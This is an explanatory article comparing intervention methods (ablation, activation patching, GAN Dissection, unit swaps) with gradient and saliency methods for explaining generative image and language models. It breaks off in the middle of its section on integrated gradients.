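# Interventions on hidden units compared with gradients and saliency maps as explanations of generative models

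## What is being explained when a model generates something

A generative model, or generator, is a neural network that produces an output such as an image, a text or a sequence of moves in a board game. A classifier, by contrast, labels an existing image or text. To produce its output, a generator computes a very large number of intermediate values, called hidden units, which a researcher can read and overwrite while the network runs. Interpretability researchers try to find out which hidden units were responsible for some feature of the output, such as the trees in a picture of a church.

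Two families of methods address this question. Intervention methods overwrite hidden units, run the rest of the network, and record how the output changes. Gradient methods leave the computation unchanged and calculate how steeply some measure of the output would rise or fall if a unit or an input changed slightly. Researchers often display the result as a saliency map, a picture in which the most influential parts are brightest. Gradients take much less computation, because one backward pass through the network yields a value for every unit, whereas interventions need a new run for each unit or group of units. How well gradients predict the effects of interventions therefore matters a great deal.

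### How generators turn noise or a prompt into an output

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. One makes images, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Only the image-making network is needed after training. It turns a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers, into an image $x$ by passing it through a stack of layers. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) split this stack at a chosen layer into $r = h(z)$ and $x = f(r)$. Here $r$ is a block of feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers laid out like the image. Each feature map counts as one hidden unit, and a single layer can have 512 of them. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also generates an image from a latent vector in one pass, but it is trained differently. One half compresses real images into latent vectors, and the other half, the decoder, rebuilds the images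 from them.

Developers train a diffusion model's network to remove noise that they have added to images. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, usually guided by a text prompt, and each pass removes a little of the noise. Each hidden unit in the network takes a new value at every pass, so anyone who wants to overwrite a unit has to specify at which passes. Masked diffusion language models apply a similar process to text, starting from a row of blanks and filling them in over several rounds, in no fixed left-to-right order.

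Most language models are autoregressive: they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt $x$ and on everything the model has written so far. The probability of a whole text with the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$ is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$P(\text{text} \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

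Models of board games can use the same design, with moves in place of words. The network is nearly always a transformer. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds twice. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then processes each position separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the stream after layer $i$ as $r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$, where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ is the MLP output. The model uses the final state to compute a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities.

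A hidden unit in a transformer can be the output of an attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention block), a direction in the residual stream, or a neuron inside an MLP block. Neurons have a particularly simple role. Each one adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by an activation that varies from token to token (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

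### Choosing the output score

Gradients and interventions both require a single number to explain. A gradient is the derivative of that number, and an intervention is measured by how much the number changes. When a classifier labels a photograph "dog", the obvious choice is the log-probability of "dog". A generative model returns a whole picture or text, so the analyst has to choose the number, called the output score.

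Bau and colleagues scored their GANs' images with a segmenter, a separate network that assigns pixels to object classes. The score for trees is the area that the segmenter labels "tree". This lets them measure the amount of tree in thousands of images without human raters, but the score also includes the segmenter's mistakes. If an ablation (an intervention that removes a unit's contribution) leaves a tree that a person would recognise but the segmenter would not, the score still falls.

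For language models, the score being explained is usually the logit or log-probability of one token, or the difference between two such values. Arora and colleagues, who studied subject-verb agreement, gave the model openings such as "The parents" and took the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", which isolates the grammatical choice. A unit that raises every logit by the same amount would change the logit of "are" but not the difference or any of the probabilities, so it would count as important only if the score were a single logit.

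### Correlation, sensitivity and effect

Once there is a score, such as the area covered by trees, one can ask which hidden units are active when trees appear, how much a slight change in a unit would change that area, and how switching the unit off affects the trees. These questions are easy to confuse.

Correlation is the easiest to establish. Bau and colleagues enlarged each feature map to the size of the image, marked the places where it exceeded a threshold, and compared the marked area with the segmenter's mask for an object class. Their measure, intersection over union, divides the area that both cover by the area that either covers, so 1 is a perfect match. One unit in a generator of dining rooms reached 0.34 for tables, across tables of very different colour, shape and viewpoint. Of the network's 14 layers, the first has almost no matching units, layers 4 to 7 have many that match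 objects and their parts, and layers from 10 on have units that match materials, edges and colours.

Such matches do not show whether a unit causes an object to appear in the image. The block $r$ contains everything the later layers need to draw the image, so it must contain information about the trees. But a unit may track trees closely even if the later layers don't use it. Bau and colleagues therefore treated matching as a first step, then forced units on and off.

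Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, arrange such claims on a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with association at the bottom, then intervention, then counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden activations, can predict refusal from some layer, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If overwriting the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has found a causal effect under the tested conditions. That does not make the layer *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The counterfactual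 question is which change in the activations would have produced a refusal on a particular prompt where the model gave in.

The sensitivity of a score $s$ to a unit $u$ is the partial derivative $\partial s / \partial u$, the slope of the score at the unit's actual value. It is more than a correlation because it comes from the network's own computation, not from a pattern across many examples. It is the effect of an infinitely small intervention on the unit, relative to the size of the change. But switching a unit off is a large change, and the slope may not stay the same between the unit's actual value and zero. For example, a tree unit may already be so active that a small change to it makes no difference, while switching it off would remove the tree.

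### The Attribution Contract

Even a precise score does not settle what an explanation of a generated text is about, because each token is first an output of the model and then an input to the next step. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes that researchers state five things whenever they publish attributions, meaning numbers that divide responsibility for a score among features. The initials spell SCOPE:

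- the model score (S), for example a logit or a log-probability;
- the conditioning (C), which is whatever the analyst holds fixed;
- the output (O) under explanation, which may be one token, a longer span or an intermediate state;
- the process (P) by which the model generates, such as left to right or by denoising;
- the eligible features (E), which are the only ones that can receive a share.

Words that are held fixed stay in the computation at their actual values instead of being deleted. The method assigns them no attribution because it does not vary them.

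In Nguyen's main example, a model receives the prompt *Translate to French: "The dog is black."* and writes *Le chien est noir*. Suppose the analyst explains *noir* with integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. If all earlier tokens can receive attribution, most of it goes to *Le chien est*, since those words help predict what comes next. If the analyst holds the French words fixed and lets only the prompt receive attribution, the attribution concentrates on *black*. With the same model, prompt and method, the analyst can also take the whole French sentence as the output and ask which words of the prompt account for it.

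Both maps of *noir* are correct for their own contract. The error, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, is to conclude that the prompt did not matter because most of the attribution falls on the model's own words. For example, an analyst who wants to know why a model inserted a false fact into a summary might find that the preceding words of the summary carry most of the attribution and the source document very little, and decide that the document played no part. The analysis shows which tokens helped to predict the next one and points towards a fix in how the model picks its words, but it does not show that the document played no part. To find out whether a passage in the document led the model astray, the analyst would have to hold the partial summary fixed and make only the document eligible for attribution.

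Nguyen measured how much attribution is open to this misreading. OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many expert blocks, answered 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset in at most 16 tokens each. When every token was eligible for attribution, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of it on average, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to the chat template's formatting tokens, much of it to the token that marks the beginning of the sequence, which has no content. These shares come from short factual answers and one attribution method, and there is no reason to expect the same split in a long essay.

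Holding the generated words fixed also changed how the prompt tokens ranked against each other. In Nguyen's test, the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.63 (1 would mean an identical order), and the two top-five lists overlapped by 56%. This is probably because the path now starts from an input that already contains the generated words, so the method averages gradients from different points.

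Changing only the score had a similar effect. Rankings for the logit and for the log-probability of the same token correlated at 0.57, those for the logit and the probability at 0.62, and those for the log-probability and the probability at 0.47. The formulas explain why. If $\ell_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, then

$$\nabla \log p_k = \nabla \ell_k - \sum_v p_v \nabla \ell_v, \qquad \nabla p_k = p_k \, \nabla \log p_k.$$

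Unlike the raw logit, the log-probability thus also depends on the competing tokens. At any single point, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by the positive factor $p_k$, so they must produce the same ranking. The low figure for probability against log-probability is possible because $p_k$ changes along the path from the blank input to the real one, so integrated gradients weights the points on that path differently in the two cases.

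Nguyen's contract for attributions to tokens and generation steps is just as useful for interventions on hidden units. To test an attribution to a stretch of text, Nguyen's rule is to alter only the eligible features and then re-score the original text. A researcher who switches off a neuron can likewise keep the original text and recompute its probability, or let the model write a new answer. In a new answer, later words may differ simply because earlier words did, and re-scoring the original text rules this out. With a diffusion model, the researcher has even more to choose from. When a masked diffusion model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", one can ask what shaped an intermediate state, which denoising stage committed the model to "Paris", or which words of the prompt did.

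### Whether single units are sensible things to explain by

Both families of methods assign numbers to units, and these numbers help a reader only if the units mean something. Most of the field has long doubted that neurons in language models do. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as the most natural unit of computation in a network but not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. If neurons are generally like this, a large effect from switching one off would be hard to interpret, because it would remove the responses to several things at once.

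The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Researchers responded by training sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite the activations as a larger set of features, which they hoped would be cleaner. The premise that neurons are polysemantic remains a common starting point, as in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026). Work on image classifiers also gives evidence against using individual neurons as the units of explanation. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that for AlexNet, an early image classifier, directions that combine many neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations.

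*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread its founding examples. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. Re-examination showed that no later part of the network reads that combination back out. The network, InceptionV1, also had design problems in its late layers. With later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Apparent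 mixtures can often be explained by how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and concedes that its percentages, which come from preliminary audits, depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report firmer measurements in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of the neurons, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

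How far this generalises is in dispute. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted the neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in its error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A list that long is not an explanation, even if each entry is readable. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that the results depend on the texts used, and asks for the same tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt.

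A different approach is to look at what a neuron contributes instead of what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this for open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, and checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper), although it looks like an arbitrary mixture if judged by its inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, but its one fixed vector could still serve different purposes on different inputs.

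Part of the disagreement comes from what people count as a unit. Arora and colleagues compared neuron activations with the outputs of the same MLP blocks, after each block has mixed its neurons together. Circuits, the sets of units that carry a behaviour, were about 100 times smaller when built from the activations. With a better attribution method, some 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the subject-verb behaviour almost perfectly, on a par with sparse autoencoders. Linsefors (2026) makes the same distinction in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, arguing that the residual stream probably uses superposition because it has to compress a great deal into few dimensions, whereas in the neurons the resulting noise would be too harmful. On present evidence, individual neurons are a defensible choice of unit in a language model, much more so than individual coordinates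 of the residual stream.

An interpretable unit is rarely enough on its own to account for what a model generates. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Image generators are similar. Bau and colleagues found that 65 of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator matched sofas. When they removed tree units from a generator of church scenes, the trees gradually diminished as they removed more units.

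## Intervening on hidden units

Researchers overwrite hidden units in a few standard ways, which differ in the value written to the unit and the run used for comparison. Both choices affect how large the unit's effect appears, and sometimes whether any effect appears.

### Ablation, insertion and activation patching

To ablate a unit, a researcher first runs the generator normally and records the output score $s$, such as the area of trees. The researcher then runs it again on the same input, but with zero or some other replacement value $a$ in the unit $u$. The measured effect is the drop in the score:

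$$\text{effect of } u = s - s_{u \leftarrow a}.$$

Each input requires one normal forward pass (a run of the network from input to output), plus another for each unit or set of units tested. Testing the 512 units of one GAN layer individually on 1,000 images therefore takes 513,000 passes, although the repeated passes can start at that layer because the intervention changes nothing before it.

Insertion forces a unit on by setting it to a chosen value, such as its average activation where the object is present. Finding this value takes a batch of ordinary runs, and each insertion then takes one pass. Ablation can only remove trees that are already in the picture, so researchers can use insertion to test whether the same units would produce a tree where there was none.

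Activation patching copies a value from one run of a model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides the method into three runs. The model first processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. It then processes a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, it processes the corrupted prompt again with one component's value replaced by the saved one. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that component carried information about which landmark the prompt mentions. Each additional component needs one more run, so testing $n$ components on one pair of prompts takes $n + 2$ runs.

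The usual score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", written LD, on a scale set by the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. Values in between are harder to interpret. If the logit for "Paris" is 4 higher than the logit for "Rome" on the clean prompt and 4 lower on the corrupted one, a patch that only erased the preference for "Rome" would score 0.5, even though the model would be equally likely to give either answer.

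Zhang and Nanda prefer this score to the probability of the right answer, which can hide components that make that answer less likely. In one of their tests, the right answer had an average probability of only 0.03 on the corrupted prompt. No patch could lower that average by more than 0.03, so measuring probability failed to detect an attention head already known to hurt performance.

The copying can also go in the other direction. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use "denoising" for copying clean values into a corrupted run and "noising" for copying corrupted values into a clean run. Denoising shows which values are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising shows which are necessary to maintain it. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a unit C becomes active only if A and B are both active. Restoring A alone in the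 corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run switches C off. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough to activate it, and corrupting either alone has no effect. Noising therefore finds every part of an AND circuit, and denoising finds every part of an OR circuit, such as a pair of attention heads that do the same job.

Denoising can also miss the early steps of a computation. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words. Restoring the head alone doesn't bring "Prize" back, but restoring the neuron alone does, because its clean value already includes the result of the earlier steps. Researchers separate such steps with path patching, which passes the changed value to one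 chosen later component and leaves the others as they were.

### Choosing the replacement value

Suppose a unit has a value of about 5 on all English text and about 0 on Italian text, and a score rises in proportion to that value. On an English prompt, setting the unit to zero removes its whole contribution to the score. Setting it to its mean over English prompts, or to its value on another English prompt, barely changes the score. Setting it to its value on the Italian translation of the same prompt again removes the whole contribution. These results are all correct, but they measure different things.

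| Value written into the unit | What the change in the score measures | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the unit contributes, including any constant part | None |
| Mean over a reference set | The unit's departure from its usual level on those inputs | One run for each input in the reference set |
| Value from a random other input | Whatever distinguishes this input from others in the set | One run on the other input |
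| Value from a matched counterfactual | Only the respect in which the two inputs differ | A suitable second input and one run on it |
| Best constant | How much worse the model does without any information from the unit | A separate optimisation for each unit |

Zero is the simplest replacement for an ablated unit's output, but a unit's neutral value need not be zero, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. Zero ablation also tends to make circuits look larger. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), a reduced model needed more components to perform well when the removed ones output zero than when they output their mean. This is probably because all components write to the same residual stream, so zeroing one that is irrelevant to the task can still disturb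 others that matter.

A matched counterfactual is the most precise option, and it lets researchers choose what to trace. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version locates the units that respond to the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates those that respond to the landmark. Patching misses components that process only what the two prompts share. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, it will not find the components that establish that the answer should be a country. The method also requires a suitable second prompt, which can be hard to construct for broad behaviours. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score texts, therefore includes zero ablation for when no contrasting pair is available.

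Zhang and Nanda found that such choices can change which components appear to matter. They studied indirect object identification, a task in which a sentence mentions two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the other. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has three attention heads that copy the right name into the answer. Zhang and Nanda missed most of these heads when they corrupted the second mention of the giver, but almost all of their techniques found all three when they corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence.

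Zhang and Nanda also compared matched prompts with an older technique that corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the numerical representation of its key words. For factual questions in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in importance around layer 16, which was barely visible with matched prompts. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occurred in training, which is also a risk with other artificial values.

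Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to measure how much of an ablation's effect comes from the replacement value itself. An ablation deletes what the unit carried about the input, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a value from another prompt may carry the wrong name. Li and Janson therefore searched for the constant that does the least damage. If $g(a)$ is the model's average error with the constant $a$ in the unit, then

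$$\min_a g(a) \le \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)]$$

for any replacement $A$ chosen without regard to the input, because an average cannot be lower than the smallest value. This covers zero, the mean and a value from a random other input. All of them delete the same information, so any damage beyond the minimum comes from what they insert.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this extra damage was most of the total. For the median attention head or MLP block, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as using a value from a random prompt, and 33.0% as much as using the mean. The choice of replacement also changed which components ranked as most important. The correlation with the ranking from matched counterfactuals was 0.59 for zero, 0.83 for the mean, and 0.91 for the best constant. A drawback of the best constant is that, on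 a narrow task, it can supply whatever all the inputs have in common, so a component that provides exactly this may look unimportant.

### How GAN Dissection finds causal units

In image generators, the founding study for this kind of work is *GAN Dissection* by Bau and colleagues. Written out, their overlap score (intersection over union) for a unit $u$ and an object class $c$ is

$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\big|}.$$

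Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the unit's enlarged feature map, and $s_c(x)$ is the area that the segmenter assigns to the class in the image $x$. The threshold $t_{u,c}$ maximizes how informative the unit's marked area is about the segmenter's area on a separate set of images. Even well-matched units overlap only partly with their objects. In *Visualizing and Understanding Generative Adversarial Networks*, a short abstract of the same work, Bau, Zhu and colleagues list units of a church generator with scores of 0.32 for trees, 0.25 for grass and 0.07 for domes.

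To measure causes, Bau and colleagues took a set of units $U$ at some locations $P$ in the feature maps. They made one image $x_a$ with these units at zero and another image $x_i$ with the units at a high value $k$, while every other unit kept its original value. For each object class, $k$ is the units' average activation where that object is present. The average causal effect is the difference between the two images, averaged over many latent vectors and locations:

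$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)].$$

They divided the areas by the average area of the class to make rare objects comparable with common ones. Each measurement takes two forced runs per image. Because the formula combines what insertion adds with what ablation removes, a set of units can score highly even if only one of the two effects is large.

Objects tend to depend on several units, so Bau and colleagues had to search for sets. There are about $4 \times 10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, far too many to try. Instead, they gave each unit a coefficient $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1. At 0 the intervention leaves the unit alone, at 1 it forces the unit completely, and in between it does so partially. With $r_P$ for the feature maps at the chosen locations, a partial ablation replaces $r_P$ with $(1-\alpha) \odot r_P$, and a partial insertion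 replaces it with $\alpha \odot k + (1-\alpha) \odot r_P$, where $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit. The search then looks for

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\big(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2\big).$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large coefficients and favours interventions that rely on few units. Bau and colleagues initialised the coefficients to the overlap scores, scaled so that the best-matching unit started at 1, and adjusted them by gradient descent. They then kept the 20 units with the largest coefficients. Gradients therefore guided the search, although the reported effects come from actual interventions.

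Bau and colleagues removed increasing numbers of units from the church generator, and removing the units found by the search deleted more trees than removing those that overlapped most with trees. This is partly expected, because the search optimises the causal effect directly, but there are also good reasons why overlap is an imperfect guide.

Overlap does not depend on how later layers use a unit, so two units with identical maps have identical scores even if the later layers multiply one by a large weight and the other by zero. Overlap is also measured one unit at a time. If the later layers draw a tree whenever either of two units is active, removing only the better-matching one leaves the tree in place. A unit active only at the trunk overlaps poorly with the whole tree, but the tree may depend on it.

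### Objects that vanish, shrink or appear

Turning off 20 of the 512 units in one layer of a conference room generator removed most of the people from the images. Other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and for windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. How easily an object can be removed also depends on the type of scene. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. In some scenes, visually similar objects such as paintings replaced the windows.

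Bau and colleagues hypothesize that this reflects how optional the object is in each type of room. Conference rooms always have chairs and bedrooms nearly always have windows, so the generator may never have learned to draw these rooms without them. Alternatively, the generator may use more than 20 units to draw chairs, in which case ablating more units would remove the chairs.

To insert doors into church scenes, Bau and colleagues switched on the same 20 door units at single locations. On buildings, a door often appeared, with an orientation, size and material that suited the building. This worked particularly well where there was already a window. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The effect of the door units thus depends on the state of the other units, which is called an interaction effect. To find where this difference arises, they followed the change through the network. The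 change grew from layer to layer up to a peak at layer 12, and it grew more near buildings than near trees or sky. They could not explain how the later layers suppress a door in the wrong place.

The same method can repair images. People looked at the ten images that activated each unit most and marked the units that went with visible flaws, which took about ten minutes for 20 units. Removing these units lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when random units were removed. Bau, Zhu and colleagues give different figures (52.87 to 32.11, and 79.0%) in *On the Units of GANs*, the record of a talk on the same work, but the improvement is similar in size.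 For the FID comparison, Bau and colleagues chose images in which the faulty units were highly active, so the gain on typical images is probably smaller.

### The role of the segmentation network

All the object measurements rely on the segmenter, which recognises 336 object classes. Bau and colleagues compared its labels with human ones for the 512 units of a living-room generator. People agreed on a word for 201 units. The segmenter confidently labelled 154 of these, and most raters judged 149 of those labels accurate. It had no confident label for the other 47. One of them was consistently active on white stripes at the top and bottom of the image, for which the segmenter has no category. A search for causal units is limited in the same way, because it can only measure effects on things the segmenter recognises.

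Distorted images are a bigger problem. In bedrooms generated by an older GAN, the segmenter mislabeled parts of the images as sky, ground and buildings, and Bau and colleagues had to exclude units associated with unrealistic images. If the segmenter mistakes the same amount of bush for tree with and without an intervention, the error cancels when the two measurements are subtracted. But an intervention that makes the image look odd may also change the segmenter's errors, and the measured effect would then include that change along with the real effect.

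### The 2020 follow-up

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended the method in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* and also applied it to classifiers. They went back to choosing units by overlap instead of optimising the causal effect. When they removed the 20 units in a church generator that best matched trees, the tree area fell by 53.3% across 10,000 images, while the buildings stayed the same. Overlap is therefore a useful way to find candidates, even if it does not find the best set.

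Where ablation removed trees, walls and windows appeared in their place. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator had already computed parts of the building that the original image did not show. The ablation alone does not establish this, because the later layers may have filled the gap only after the trees were removed. To distinguish these explanations, one could check whether the building units were already active in the areas covered by trees during the normal run.

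The follow-up also shows that a unit can match an object well without being necessary for generating it. The activation of one window unit in a kitchen generator predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the image would contain a large window. But the generator also produced large windows when this unit was inactive, so other units can probably produce them too.

Bau and colleagues studied a scene classifier that could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy. Removing the 20 most important of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer reduced this to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while keeping only those 20 units in the layer gave 77.7%. Removing the 20 units barely changed accuracy across all 365 types of scene, which fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. An average over hundreds of classes can therefore hide the near-total loss of one, which may help to explain why *Revisiting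 the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing others.

### Swapping groups of units between images

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, needed neither a segmenter nor any labels. They generated two images from independent latent vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$ and recorded the hidden units of one layer in both runs. They then repeated the first run with a group of units $\mathcal{E}$ set to its values from the second. These are the same three runs as in activation patching, but the two inputs are unrelated instead of matched. Averaged over many pairs, the change at each pixel gives an influence map:

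$$\text{IM}(\mathcal{E}) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\,\big|Y_{\mathcal{E} \leftarrow v(z_2)}(z_1) - Y(z_1)\big|,$$

where $Y(z_1)$ is the original image and $v(z_2)$ holds the values copied from the second run. The formula uses absolute values because a swap may brighten a pixel in one pair and darken it in the next, and the changes would otherwise cancel. The map therefore shows where a group of units has an effect, but not what the effect is.

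To find the groups, Besserve and colleagues made an influence map for each unit, smoothed it, and kept the quarter of the pixels with the strongest effect. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates all the maps as sums of a few template patterns, and assigned each unit to the template that contributed most to its map. For a VAE trained on faces, three templates worked best, corresponding to the background, the face and the hair. When they repeated the grouping on overlapping subsets of the units, more than 90% of the shared units were assigned to the same group. With four templates, the agreement was considerably lower. Swapping the face group gave one person the facial features of another but didn't change the hair.

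In two larger, later GANs, BEGAN and BigGAN, the researchers had to swap units in two successive layers to get clear effects. With BigGAN, which generates many kinds of objects, they could change the background behind a bird while keeping the bird much the same. Swapping units between a koala and a teddy bear produced a teddy bear in a tree, but also an animal with the toy's texture and the koala's colour.

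Besserve and colleagues call a swap faithful if the unmodified generator could have produced the resulting image from some latent vector. This is guaranteed if the swapped group of units is modular, meaning that each of its possible values can occur with every state of the other units. Copied values have an advantage over zeros because the generator produced them in a normal run, but they may still clash with the rest of the layer. A user may want an unusual combination, such as a teddy bear in a tree, so a clash is not always a fault.

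The two 2018 studies complement each other. Bau and colleagues could identify what a set of units does, but only for objects that the segmenter recognises. Besserve and colleagues could find groups of units that nobody had thought to look for, but people had to choose the number of groups and interpret them by eye.

### What later work kept

Researchers still use the same basic procedure. According to *Network Bending*, a paper on manipulating generative models for creative purposes, the approach has spread to music generation. Others have intervened on diffusion models, where the method is called causal tracing, and on a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Activation patching in language models comes separately from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for tracing an effect through intermediate variables, but it works the same way as Besserve and colleagues' swaps.

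The definition of a unit has broadened. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any single number the network computes from its input, which includes neurons, feature-map channels, directions in activation space and the features of sparse autoencoders. In language models, matched prompts have mostly replaced random pairs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend matched prompts because they let a researcher vary one property and hold the others fixed.

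Testing sets of units remains important. When Zhang and Nanda patched 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one by one.

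## Gradients and saliency maps for generators

A generator has far more sets of hidden units than anyone can test by intervention. Gradients cover every unit at once, but they answer a narrower question. For an output score $s$ and a hidden unit $u$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{s_{u \leftarrow u + \varepsilon} - s}{\varepsilon},$$

where $s_{u \leftarrow u + \varepsilon}$ is the score after an intervention that raises the unit by $\varepsilon$. The input and the other units in the same layer stay fixed during this infinitely small change, while the later layers respond. If the gradient is 3, raising the unit by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03, but raising it by 10 need not raise the score by 30.

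### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

The gradient does not measure how active a unit is, so researchers often multiply it by the unit's value, a method called gradient times input, $u \cdot \partial s / \partial u$. If the score is a weighted sum, $s = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2$, the gradient gives the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, while gradient times input gives the contributions $w_1 u_1$ and $w_2 u_2$, which are exactly what zero ablation of each unit would remove from the score. Attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of activation patching, uses a similar product but replaces the unit's value with the difference in that value between two inputs.

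Both the gradient and this product can miss an important feature if the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is 0, so both methods assign $x$ no importance, although $x$ is the only input and accounts for the whole rise.

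Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and multiplies the average by the distance. For a model $F$ and feature $i$,

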